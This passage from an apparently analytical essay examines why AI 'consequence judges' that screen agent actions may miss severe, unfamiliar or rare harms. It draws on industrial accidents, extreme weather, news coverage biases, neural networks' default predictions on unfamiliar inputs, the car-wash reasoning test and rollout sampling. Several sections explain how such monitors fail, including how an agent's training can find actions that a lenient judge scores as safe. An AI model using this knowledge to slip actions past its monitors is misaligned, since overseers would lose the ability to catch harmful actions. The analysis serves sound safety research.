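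Floods and droughts offer a partial test of the argument. Kreibich and colleagues compared 45 pairs of floods or droughts that struck the same area an average of 16 years apart. Communities generally learned from the first event, and their vulnerability fell in 80% of the pairs. In ten pairs, the second event did less damage although it was at least as strong as the first. Barcelona lost €33.6 million to a flood in 1995 but only €3.5 million to a somewhat stronger one in 2018, after investing heavily in drainage and early warning.

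In seven pairs, though, the second event was much stronger than the first and probably stronger than anything local people had experienced. It did more damage in six of those seven. In Malmö, Sweden, a cloudburst in 2014 overwhelmed the sewers and caused about €66 million of damage, compared with about €6 million from a flood a few years earlier. Kreibich and colleagues suggest that damage rose because levees and reservoirs work only up to a design limit, and because people usually improve their defences only after a disaster.

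These results fit the prevention argument but don't prove it, since a much stronger flood would tend to do more damage even in a place with no defences. The unprecedented floods were also novel only in their size, because people in Malmö already knew that heavy rain can flood a basement.

### Toulouse and Buncefield

Industrial accidents provide clearer examples of hazards that people failed to recognise. In Europe, the operator of a dangerous site has to write a safety report describing the accidents that could happen there. On 21 September 2001, a warehouse of ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse, killing 30 people and causing €1.5 billion of damage. The worst accident described in the factory's safety report was a fire in the ammonium nitrate store.

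On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot in England. More than 250,000 litres escaped and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, injuring 43 people and causing £1 billion of damage. The worst accident anticipated in the site's safety report was a large fire in a pool of spilled fuel. *Prevention of atypical accident scenarios* (Paltrinieri, Cozzani and colleagues, 2012) explains that neither the industry nor the authorities thought an overfilled tank could cause such a powerful explosion.

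*Atypical Accident Scenarios* (Paltrinieri, Øien and colleagues, 2013) calls accidents like these "atypical" because analysts leave them out when they differ from what the analysts expect to go wrong or from the standard worst case. In both reports, the analysts had imagined an accident with the dangerous material, but it was milder than the one that happened, as the blind-spot argument predicts.

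Severe ammonium nitrate explosions had occurred decades before Toulouse. Before Buncefield, vapour clouds had exploded at oil depots in Houston in 1962, Baytown in 1977, Newark in 1983, Naples in 1985, Saint-Herblain in 1991, Jacksonville in 1993 and Laem Chabang in 1999. Specialists knew about these accidents, but the people who wrote safety reports often did not. *Lessons Learned from Toulouse and Buncefield Disasters* (Paltrinieri, Dechy and colleagues, 2012) therefore recommends better use of past experience rather than a new method of analysis.

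The word "unrecognised" in the prevention argument therefore covers two situations. Sometimes nobody knows about a hazard. Carbon capture plants, for instance, may have dangers that only the first accident will reveal. Perhaps more often, somebody knows about the hazard but the people in charge of the site do not. A language model could help a great deal with the second problem, because it may have been trained on accident reports from many industries and countries that no single safety analyst has read.

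### How much of the danger is already on record

A study of chemical accidents suggests that the second situation is very common. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) examined 167 incidents over 21 years involving chemicals that can react violently, on their own or when mixed. Of these incidents, 48 killed a total of 108 people. According to *CSB Study & Report* (2004), a summary by the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, the information that could have prevented the incidents was already public in more than 90% of cases.

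If the same proportion held in the example with 100 hazards, nine of the ten unrecognised hazards would be on record somewhere and one would be novel. Someone who knew the entire record and could apply it would then find one of the 10.9 remaining disasters unfamiliar, about 9% instead of 92%. The prevention argument can therefore hold for safety analysts but largely fail for a language model trained on much of that record.

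The 90% figure probably makes the task look easier than it is. The investigators searched the literature after each accident, when they already knew which chemicals had reacted and under what conditions. A judge would have to make the connection beforehand, from a routine instruction that resembles thousands of harmless ones. The study shows that the knowledge existed, but not that anyone could easily have recognised when it applied.

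The study also found that more than half of the incidents involved chemicals that the existing process-safety rules did not cover, according to ISHN's *Reactives need tighter regulation, says U.S. Chemical Safety Board*. This gives the prevention argument some support, because if the rules worked, we would expect the remaining accidents to involve chemicals they didn't cover. But the figure means little unless we know how much of the industry's work involved such chemicals. If that share was also more than half, the rules may have made no difference.

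### Well-defended systems fail through combinations of faults

Accident researchers have another reason to expect severe accidents to be unusual. Engineers try to design dangerous systems so that no single fault can cause a disaster. If they succeed, a disaster requires several faults at once, while a minor mishap may require only one.

In a review of accident models, Delorme discusses two well-known versions of this idea. The organisational theorist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and where one failure quickly leads to another. The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

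There are also many more combinations of faults than single faults. A system with 50 parts that can each fail in one way has 50 possible single faults, 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible sets of three. Engineers can study all 50 single faults, but no accident record will contain more than a small fraction of the sets of three. An accident that takes three faults is therefore likely to be the first of its exact kind.

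Buncefield fits this description. The tank's level gauge failed, and so did a separate switch meant to detect overfilling. The switch had been out of action since a test the day before, and the contractor responsible for it did not fully understand how it worked. The depot's supervisors also had no independent way to see whether fuel was flowing through some of the incoming pipelines, or how fast. Paltrinieri and colleagues conclude that the accident came from a series of failures at different levels of the organisation rather than one uncommon event.

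Whether such an accident counts as novel depends on how much detail the description includes. No earlier accident combined the same gauge, switch and misunderstanding between companies, but there had been several in which a petrol tank was overfilled and its vapour exploded. The same is true of any event, so the useful level of detail for a consequence judge is the one at which a precedent would let it predict the harm. Here, knowing that overfilled tanks can explode would have been enough to treat a faulty level switch as serious.

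Combinations of failures can also be more likely than they look. If three safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, independently, they all fail together one time in a million. But if a careless contractor maintains all three, one mistake can disable them together. At Buncefield, the same contractor installed and maintained both the gauge and the switch. A disaster that requires several faults may therefore have a single ordinary cause with many precedents, such as poor maintenance.

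The argument from combinations is better support for the idea that severe harms are indirect than for the idea that they are novel. In Kyoto, renaming the variable was harmless by itself, and so was overwriting the script when it wasn't running. A judge that looked at either step alone would have found nothing wrong, however many accident reports it had read.

### The record may not contain the worst case

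Even a complete record of past disasters covers a limited period. If the next event comes from the same distribution as the 100 events on record, it has a 1 in 101 chance of being larger than all of them. How much this matters depends on the tail of the distribution.

If harm follows an exponential distribution, which has a light tail, an event that breaks the record will typically be about a fifth larger than the old record, and all such events together account for about 5% of the expected harm. If harm instead has a heavy tail, with the probability of exceeding $x$ equal to $x^{-1.5}$ for every $x$ above 1, a record-breaking event is just as improbable, but it will on average be three times as large as the old record, and such events account for about 19% of the expected harm.

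Weather records show that a short history can mislead. In 2021, the temperature in Lytton, Canada, reached 49.6 °C, 5.2 °C above the previous record in measurements going back to 1917. Kelder, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) warn in *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather* that statisticians who have only a few decades of records can systematically underestimate extremes, and that an event may even look impossible in their calculations shortly before it happens.

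A longer record often contains the missing precedent. The German river Ahr flooded disastrously in 2021, but extreme floods had also occurred there in 1804 and 1910. September 2024 was Oxford's wettest month in more than 200 years, but September 1774 was wetter. A language model may have been trained on descriptions of such events in old chronicles and local histories that an engineer with 50 years of measurements would never consult. But it can't have been trained on records that exist only on paper, and Kelder and colleagues note that archives still hold many of these.

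An event can be larger than any before it and still be easy to imagine. A judge trained on accounts of large floods could extrapolate to a larger one, as engineers do when they fit a statistical distribution to past extremes. Extrapolation is harder when a larger event has effects that smaller ones do not, as when a flood rises above a levee that held back all earlier floods.

### Disasters that leave no observers

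Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate risks from observed frequencies will systematically underestimate catastrophes that are incompatible with the existence of observers, because nobody would be left to record them. The anthropic shadow is the set of possible histories that no observer could find in their own past.

In their example, a supervolcano has a probability $p=0.5$ of erupting in each period, and humanity has a probability $q=0.1$ of surviving each eruption. If humanity is still alive at the end, the past probably contained unusually few eruptions. Survivors should expect to find that eruptions occurred in a fraction

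$$\frac{pq}{1-p+pq}=\frac{0.05}{0.55}=\frac{1}{11}$$

of past periods. The true rate is 5.5 times as high, so it may seem that survivors should multiply the observed frequency by 5.5.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the calculation but not the conclusion. The calculation starts from a known rate and works out what survivors would see. Real survivors have to reason in the opposite direction, from what they see to the unknown rate. Suppose they find $k$ eruptions in $n$ periods, none of them fatal. For any possible rate $p$, the probability of that exact history is

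$$(pq)^k(1-p)^{n-k}=q^k\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The factor $q^k$ doesn't depend on the rate, so it doesn't affect which rate fits best. The rest is the formula for the probability of $k$ heads in $n$ coin tosses, so the best-fitting rate is $k/n$.

A case with one eruption in eleven periods shows what happens to the factor of 5.5. Suppose the survivors are choosing between a true rate of 1/2 and a true rate of 1/11. Given that humanity survived, exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely if the rate is 1/2. But surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely if the rate is 1/11. Together, these effects favour 1/11 by about 72 to 1. Thomas argues that believers in the anthropic shadow have counted the first effect and neglected the second.

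The intuition behind the shadow comes from cases like fishing with a net too coarse to hold small fish, where a catch of large fish is no evidence of how many small ones are in the pond. Thomas replies that survival is different, because a long period of survival would be surprising if fatal eruptions were common. He imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and could have found that an eruption had wiped out humanity. She has the same geological evidence as the people on Earth, so she should arrive at the same estimate.

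Some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world imply that a person should adjust ordinary probabilities when an event affects how many observers exist. Thomas rejects this adjustment but acknowledges that the question is controversial. He still seems right on the main point, that being unable to observe a disaster does not by itself make the observed frequency too low.

The anthropic shadow therefore gives little reason to think that a judge trained on human history would underestimate the rate of supervolcanoes or asteroid impacts. Thomas's reply helps less with new technologies, which have no long record from which to estimate a rate. An unbiased rate also doesn't give the judge an example of the harm to learn from. Human extinction is novel by definition, so a language model can learn about it only from theory, fiction and the extinction of other species.

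### Severe harms that everyone knows about

Wars, pandemics and bank runs are a serious problem for the prevention argument. People have recognised these dangers for centuries and written about them extensively, but still can't reliably prevent them. The argument's first premise is true of these harms, since governments do build barriers against them, but the barriers often fail.

Familiar kinds of disaster also account for a great deal of harm. The Second World War and the influenza pandemic of 1918 each killed tens of millions of people, while the explosion at Toulouse killed 30. Adding one much larger familiar disaster can reverse the result of the earlier example. If it causes 100 times as much harm as each of the others, and nobody can block it, the ten unfamiliar disasters make up only 9% of the total harm, although they are still most of the disasters by number.

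Which kind of harm matters more depends on what the judge checks. Engineers can block most of the known ways to lose data on a server, so the prevention argument may fit that case well. A judge that checks advice to a health ministry or a central bank would have to assess old dangers that nobody has learned to control.

A familiar harm can start in an unfamiliar way. It is well known that depositors may rush to withdraw their money if they think a bank is about to fail, but it is much harder to tell which of a bank's many routine announcements will start the rush. The millions of words written about past bank runs would help a judge describe a run, but the judge would still have to see how a particular announcement leads to one.

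### Newspapers report dramatic deaths far more than common ones

Training text does not describe harms in proportion to how often they happen. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) counted the deaths that a local newspaper reported from each of 41 causes. Nineteen of the causes never appeared, including diabetes and breast cancer. Homicide was 23% less common than suicide, but the newspaper reported it 9.6 times as often and gave it 15 times as much space.

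News coverage of causes of death is still out of proportion to the number of people they kill. Our World in Data compared deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with coverage of those causes in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths but received 7% of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and for terrorism the ratio was more than 18,000. The three outlets' coverage was similar despite their different politics.

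People can write often about a harm that rarely happens, so we can be less confident that a language model has seldom read about severe harms just because they seldom happen. A model that estimated how often things happen by counting how often people write about them would greatly overestimate how common terrorism is.

People seem to make this mistake less consistently than psychologists once thought. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed the 1978 data together with later studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media over-represented dramatic causes of death in all three countries, but people reliably overestimated dramatic causes compared with undramatic ones only in the original American data. The combined data favoured the hypothesis of no such bias. Pachur suggests that people rely on how their friends, relatives and acquaintances have died rather than on the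 news. A language model lacks this personal experience, but its training data include mortality statistics, which could serve the same purpose.

Over-reporting favours dramatic harms, which aren't necessarily the most severe. A murder and a fatal heart attack each kill one person, but the murder is far more likely to make the news. A harm that builds up slowly and affects millions of people may get little attention because it doesn't become news on any particular day. Indirect harms are especially likely to be of this kind. The extra coverage should therefore help a judge most with sudden, violent events whose danger is easy to see, and least with severe harms that arrive gradually.

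News stories also concentrate on the disaster and often give little detail about the ordinary decisions that led to it. An article about Buncefield would describe the explosion and the smoke, while the switch left disabled after a test might appear only in the official investigation years later. A consequence judge has to predict the explosion from the disabled switch, so one detailed accident report may be more useful than thousands of articles about the fire.

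## What a judge predicts for cases unlike its training data

Even a judge trained on every published accident report will have to score actions that no report describes. Its score for an unfamiliar input (a case unlike its training data) can be wrong in two ways, which need different remedies.

Sometimes the input is recognisably strange. For example, an agent might propose a command in an industrial-pump control language that barely appears in the judge's training text. The judge then has little to base a prediction on, and its score may drift towards the default it gives for uninformative inputs. At other times the action looks ordinary but the circumstances have changed, as when engineers in Kyoto overwrote a script that was still running. The judge may then make the error of mistaken familiarity, giving the action, with high confidence, the score that fits the ordinary case.

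A simplified formula keeps the two errors apart. Let $g(x)$ be the typical harm of the known actions that $x$ most resembles, $c$ the default, and $w(x)$ a number from 0 to 1 for how familiar $x$ looks to the judge. The predicted harm is then roughly

$$J(x)=w(x)\,g(x)+\bigl(1-w(x)\bigr)\,c.$$

For the pump command, $w$ is near 0 and the score is near $c$. For the Kyoto script, $w$ is near 1 and the score is near $g(x)$, the negligible harm of routine updates. Raising $c$ makes the judge more careful with the pump command but hardly changes the script's score. The script also wouldn't trigger a rule that sends unfamiliar cases to a human.

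### Unfamiliar inputs pull predictions towards a constant

Machine-learning researchers have often described neural networks as erratic and overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more regular pattern. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved towards one constant value. This value was often close to the optimal constant prediction, the single answer that minimises training loss when the network ignores its input:

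$$c^*=\arg\min_c\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathcal L(c,y_i).$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct answer for training example $i$, and the loss $\mathcal L$ is the penalty for predicting $c$ instead.

The constant that a network falls back on for unfamiliar inputs depends on the loss used to train it. With squared error, the network predicts the average answer in its training data. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing between categories, it gives each category a probability equal to that category's share of the training data. A network trained to predict both a value and its uncertainty gives the average with a wide margin of error, so its output at least shows that the uncertainty is high.

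Kang and colleagues found the trend with all three losses and across eight datasets, including product reviews and photographs of skin lesions. To measure how unfamiliar each set of new inputs was, they trained a small separate model to tell those inputs from the training data. The more easily it could do this, the more unfamiliar they considered the inputs.

The evidence for text is the weakest. It comes from one dataset of Amazon reviews and one small language model, DistilBERT. The test set included only reviews that the model had misclassified, which was meant to make them more unfamiliar. Classifiers are usually less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the predictions towards the constant.

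The explanation lies in how each layer of a network transforms its input. The layer multiplies the input $h$ by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a constant vector $b$, and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to produce $\sigma(Wh+b)$. Training makes $W$ respond strongly to the few directions that matter for the training examples. The internal representation of an unfamiliar input points largely in other directions, so $Wh$ is small. This effect grows in later layers, until the constants determine most of the output. Kang and colleagues also calculated what the network would predict if the representation in a late layer were zero, leaving only the constants, and found that it was close to the optimal constant prediction.

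The pattern has exceptions. When the researchers altered images of digits specifically to fool a classifier, its internal representations grew larger and its predictions moved away from the constant. This matters for a judge whose scores train an agent, because training searches for actions that score well, much as an attacker searches for images that fool a classifier.

Another exception was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Its estimates rose as the researchers added more specks of noise to the pictures. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. This is a simple form of mistaken familiarity, in which the network responded to something new as if it were a familiar feature.

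### A default of almost no harm

Suppose a developer trains a judge on 1,000 actions, of which 20 caused a harm of 10 and the rest caused none. The constant prediction that minimizes squared error is the average harm, 0.2. The judge would predict about 0.2 for an action unlike any of these, even a catastrophe with a harm of 1,000. If it approves every action with a predicted harm below 0.5, it would approve the catastrophe.

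Other ways of training on the same kind of data lead to very different defaults:

| Training choice | Default predicted harm | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.2 | Approve |
| Absolute error | 0 | Approve |
| Squared error, with errors on harmful actions counted 49 times | 5 | Block |
| Squared error, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions | 5 | Block |
| A loss that targets the 99th percentile of harm | 10 | Block |

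A judge trained to minimize absolute error predicts 0 by default. The best constant prediction under that loss is the median, which is 0 because most actions are harmless. If unfamiliar actions are harmful as often as the original training actions, a judge whose cautious default blocks them all stops 49 harmless actions for every harmful one.

A default of 0.2 is too low, and so a blind spot, only if unfamiliar actions are more harmful on average than the training actions. The prevention argument gives some reason to expect that they are.

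The default's effect on an agent depends on the agent's alternatives. If the agent can use a familiar command with a predicted harm of 0, it will choose that over an unfamiliar command with a predicted harm of 0.2, so the default makes it slightly more careful. But if every familiar command has a predicted harm of 1, the agent will choose the unfamiliar one.

The actual default could also be higher than 0.2. Kang and colleagues prove that, for a simplified network, the final constant depends only on the labels of borderline training examples. If half of the borderline actions are harmful, but only 2% of all actions are, the default could be much higher than the average.

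Developers can also choose the default deliberately. In another of the 2023 experiments, a network had to name the object in a photograph or abstain. A right answer earned +1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. One version learned to predict the reward for each option. With ten categories, naming the same one every time is right a tenth of the time, so the average reward is

$$0.1\times 1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5.$$

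Abstaining is therefore the best choice for a network that knows nothing about the picture. The version that predicted rewards abstained more often as the pictures became noisier. A standard classifier did about as well on familiar pictures but never abstained, because abstention was never the correct label in its training. On four datasets, the version that predicted rewards increasingly outperformed the classifier as the pictures became less familiar.

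The same rewards would not make a harm judge cautious, because most actions are harmless, whereas a category picked at random is usually wrong. Suppose approving a harmless action earns +1, approving a harmful one earns $-k$, and passing the case to a human earns 0. If 2% of actions are harmful, approval earns $0.98-0.02k$ on average. If $k=4$, that average is 0.9, so the judge would approve by default. It would pass cases to a human by default only if $k$ exceeded 49.

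### How fine-tuning sets a language model's default

Language models learn from general text before developers fine-tune them for a task, so their default predictions may differ from the average of the fine-tuning labels. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) investigated this with Llama 2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They treated a question as unfamiliar if the model did badly on it before fine-tuning. The model has trouble learning the answers to such questions, but it can still reduce its loss by learning the best blind guess for all of them. The researchers expected it to make the same guess on new unfamiliar questions.

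The experiments confirmed this. In one multiple-choice test, the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were half B and half C. On new unfamiliar questions, the fine-tuned model divided its probability between B and C. In a trivia test, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know". The model then gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. When the researchers assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels regardless of familiarity, the model gave that reply about equally often at every level of familiarity. So the model said "I don't know" more often on unfamiliar questions only when its training had paired the phrase with questions it lacked the knowledge to answer.

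The researchers also fine-tuned reward models, which are closer to a consequence judge because they score answers, to give correct answers a 1 and false answers a 0. The scores for new unfamiliar answers, whether true or false, drifted towards 1 when all the unfamiliar training answers were correct and towards 0 when they were all false. In both cases, half of the familiar training answers were correct.

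A reward model can accidentally learn to give high scores to claims it can't check. Kang and colleagues trained a standard reward model on biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5, a different model. Some of the claims were true but the reward model couldn't check them, so it learned to score such claims highly and vastly overestimated the quality of unfamiliar answers. They trained a second, "conservative" reward model on Llama 2's own answers, which were more often false when the subject was unfamiliar. It did not overestimate unfamiliar answers. They then used each reward model to train a model to write. In biographies, 53% of the claims were true with the standard reward model and 64% with the conservative one. In plot summaries, the shares were 54% and 80%.

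A developer could easily give a consequence judge the same kind of generous default. Famous disasters are well covered in a language model's pretraining data, so the unfamiliar cases in the fine-tuning data may be mainly routine actions in specialised systems, nearly all of them harmless. A judge fine-tuned on this data would learn to score unfamiliar cases as safe, however many famous disasters the data included. To make the default more cautious, the developer would have to add obscure accidents.

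### Judges with no training on harm labels

Most consequence judges are large language models that a developer only prompts to predict an action's effects. They have no set of harm labels from which to calculate a default prediction. Experiments with unanswerable questions give some idea of how these models behave when they lack the information they need.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Larger models were hardly better at recognising when not to answer, and fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average. Models may still detect such questions, since *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, even when they answer an unsolvable one.

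Longer reasoning may make a judge's predictions worse. In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) ran a preregistered experiment on seven models with questions involving deep uncertainty, such as forecasts of one-off events. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on these questions by about 17 percentage points but did not cause a similar drop on comparable questions with definite answers. The result comes from a single author and was less certain for the two most advanced models, so it needs replication.

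It would therefore be unwise to rely on a prompted judge to abstain when it should. But if it answers instead, it might predict too much harm as easily as too little. Developers train many language models to be careful about danger, so a prompted judge could lean toward predicting harm by default. The calculation that gives 0.2 applies to a judge trained on harm labels, and there is no good reason to assume the same figure for a prompted one.

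### Impossible events that fit the topic

Mistaken familiarity can occur with ordinary inputs, but only if the judge had the information it needed. If the input shows that a script is running and the judge still scores an update to that script as routine, the update's resemblance to routine ones has misled the judge. If nothing in the input reveals that the script is running, even an ideal judge will score the update as routine, so the error is not mistaken familiarity.

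Language models may be prone to this because the topic of a text strongly affects which words they predict. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to sentences in which a car gets a parking ticket from a brake or from an explorer. An explorer could issue a parking ticket and a brake could not, but "brake" fits the topic of cars. On pairs like this, every model tested gave the impossible event the higher probability at least half the time. The models did much better when the impossible word was unrelated to the topic.

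No model in the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, scored above chance on these pairs at any point in training, although accuracy generally improved on easier comparisons.

The test covers only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does something that only a living thing can do. It used base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and the researchers measured the probability of each sentence instead of asking the models whether the event could happen. Sentence probabilities are still relevant to a world model, because a language model produces a rollout by choosing probable words one after another. A rollout might therefore contain outcomes that fit the topic but are impossible in the situation.

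Language models do better when the wording isn't misleading. *Shades of Zero* (2025) tested them on four kinds of event: ordinary (baking a cake inside an oven), unusual (inside an air fryer), impossible (inside a freezer) and nonsensical (inside a sigh). On average, models from GPT-2 to Llama-3 70B gave ordinary events the highest probability, followed by the other three in that order. A simpler model that counted word sequences couldn't separate the four kinds, so the neural networks had learned more than which phrases are common. People also found the task difficult, and labelled 12% of the impossible events as improbable.

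A language model may also distinguish possible from impossible events better than its sentence probabilities suggest. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) averaged the differences between a model's internal representations of paired sentences, such as one about a probable event and one about an impossible one. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this average difference classified new pairs at least as well as sentence probabilities did, and sometimes far better, including on pairs designed to mislead.

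In one example, Michaelov and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B to predict what percentage of people would say that someone could stay awake for five years. The prediction was 60% from the model's sentence probabilities and 25% from its internal representations. The true figure was 5%. A judge asked directly what is possible might draw on the knowledge in those representations, so the study's results may understate how well prompted judges would do.

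### The car wash test

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether you should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away if you want to wash your car. Most language models recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash. The short distance makes walking look sensible, just as routine wording can make a command look safe.

A model might answer "drive" without understanding the problem, simply because it favours driving in every such case. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 100 pairs of questions that differ by only a word or two. In one pair, changing a couch to a lamp removes the constraint and reverses the correct answer. The paper defines selectivity as $S=p_A-p_R$, where $p_A$ is the share of answers that choose the cautious option when the constraint applies and $p_R$ is the share that choose it when the constraint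 is absent. A model that always chooses the cautious option has a perfect $p_A$ but a selectivity of 0.

Their results for four of the ten models, and for the people who checked the questions, were as follows:

| | Cautious option, constraint applies | Cautious option, constraint absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
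| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models applied constraints that were absent more often than they missed constraints that were present. On the whole, this counts against the blind-spot argument, since a judge with the same tendency would raise too many false alarms. A test consisting only of harmful actions would overstate such a judge's accuracy.

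But the misses were concentrated in one kind of question. When something had to be present at the destination, as with the car wash, the models chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for every other kind. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. The same model can therefore both overreact and have blind spots. *BrainBench* (2026) finds an average accuracy of 40% on similar puzzles with a hidden physical constraint. Its explanation is that models have learned that a car has to be at the car wash but fail to apply this when the usual answer is to walk.

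Li and colleagues also tested seven open models at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The need to bring the car should have ruled out walking, but it only made walking less attractive, by a roughly constant amount at every distance. Six of the seven models recommended walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

If a consequence judge weighs evidence in this way, it can approve an action that looks routine enough despite a decisive warning. Suppose the routine look of a script update adds 6 to the natural logarithm of the odds of approval, and the fact that the script is running subtracts 4. That leaves 2, or odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of approval. An ideal judge would also add up the evidence, but it would give the fact that the script is running enough weight to prevent approval.

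The stakes in these questions are trivial, so the experiment can't show whether models miss severe harms more often than minor ones. A judge that mistakes unfamiliar cases for familiar ones would miss severe harms more often if they were more likely than minor harms to begin with routine-looking actions. That is plausible in well-defended systems, where a disaster requires several faults that each look minor.

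### Reasoning, hints and new facts

Asking a judge to reason might bring out knowledge it already has. Li and colleagues tried three general prompts on four models. Telling the models to think step by step changed selectivity by at most 0.013. Prompting DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised selectivity by 0.041, the only statistically reliable improvement among the twelve combinations of prompt and model. Some of the models may already reason before they answer, which would leave such prompts with little to add.

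More specific prompts can make a model overreact. When prompted to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, DeepSeek R1 chose the cautious option 31 percentage points more often in cases where the constraint was absent, with no gain in cases where it was present.

Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they used GPT-5.4 to grade answers. When its instructions named the constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in cases where the constraint no longer applied. When it had only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 responses correctly. If a developer gives a consequence judge a list of known hazards, the judge may therefore report those hazards in cases where they are absent.

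A judge also has to revise its prediction when circumstances change. *DERELAB* (2026) measures how often models keep their first prediction after new facts have reversed the correct answer. On problems with rules that hold unless there is an exception, GPT-5.1 kept its original prediction in 43% of such conversations and GPT-5-mini in 2%. On problems about properties that categories inherit from one another, GPT-5.1's rate was 5%. Some models had the opposite fault. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, often changed its prediction in response to new facts that should have made no difference. Because results vary so much across models and types of problem, a developer can't assume that a judge that approved an update while the script was idle will change its verdict when told the script has started running.

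## How improbable events and long causal chains drop out of a simulation

A judge can correctly describe every causal link behind a disaster and still leave the disaster out of its simulation. A language model would probably answer yes if asked separately whether overwriting a running script is risky and whether a delete command with an empty variable can erase the wrong files. To predict the loss at Kyoto University, it would have to connect these two facts without being prompted. Most of its rollouts of such an update would end well, as they should, because most such updates are harmless.

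### A 1-in-10,000 outcome in 100 rollouts

Suppose a world model has every probability exactly right, and an action leads to a catastrophe with probability $p$. The chance that at least one of $N$ independent rollouts contains the catastrophe is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, a judge that runs 100 rollouts has about a 1% chance of simulating the catastrophe at least once. It needs about 30,000 rollouts to raise that chance to 95%. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SafePred took about 7.7 seconds per check on one benchmark. At that speed, 30,000 rollouts run one after another would take about 64 hours.

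The average over the rollouts is still unbiased. If the catastrophe has a harm of 10,000, the action's expected harm is 1. The judge predicts a harm of 0 in about 99 checks out of 100 and a harm of about 100 in the other, which averages out to 1. But a developer who checks the action only once will almost always get a prediction of no harm.

The table shows how this affects four actions that all have an expected harm of 1. The judge approves an action if the average harm in its 100 rollouts is below 0.5, so it ought to block all four.

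| Harm if it happens | Probability | Chance that the judge approves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

The judge misses the severe harms far more often than the milder ones, even though its world model makes no mistakes. Sampling alone can therefore produce the pattern expected from the blind-spot argument, if the more severe harms are also rarer.

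Sampling noise matters less in training, where the judge scores the same kind of action many times. Over 300 checks it runs 30,000 rollouts, and one very bad score may be enough to train the agent to avoid the action. This protection disappears if the developer limits how bad a score can be. With a worst possible score of −10, the rare bad check lowers the action's average score by only 0.1, compared with 1 without the limit.

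A judge can also skip the sampling and ask the language model for the probability of each outcome, but the prompt or the model still has to name the catastrophe as a possibility. Methods that steer sampling towards rare outcomes need fewer rollouts, although *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) finds that some of them often estimate the probability of the rarest events as zero.

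Rollouts may contain even fewer rare events than the model's probabilities imply. *Heads or Tails* (2025) gives the example of a language model that simulates a coin and assigns heads a slightly higher probability than tails. If the program always picks the most probable word, every toss comes up heads, however many tosses it simulates. Lowering the temperature, a sampling setting, has a milder effect of the same kind because it shifts probability towards the likeliest words. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEPRED*, ran all their models at a temperature of 0.3. If an outcome depends on the rarer of two possible words, and that word has a probability of 1 in 10,000, this temperature cuts its chance to about 1 in 20 trillion.

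The formula also assumes that the rollouts are independent. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning can narrow a language model's outputs to a small part of its range while each output still looks good by itself. A hundred rollouts from such a model may repeat the same few scenarios in different words.

### Crashes missing from driving simulations

So far the world model's probabilities have been right, but they can also be wrong. One possible cause is training data with few disasters. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested this on models that generate video of what a car's front camera will record next. The researchers took 100 recorded crashes and gave each model the camera image from half a second before the impact, along with the path the car took. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in only 9% and 12% of the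 scenes.

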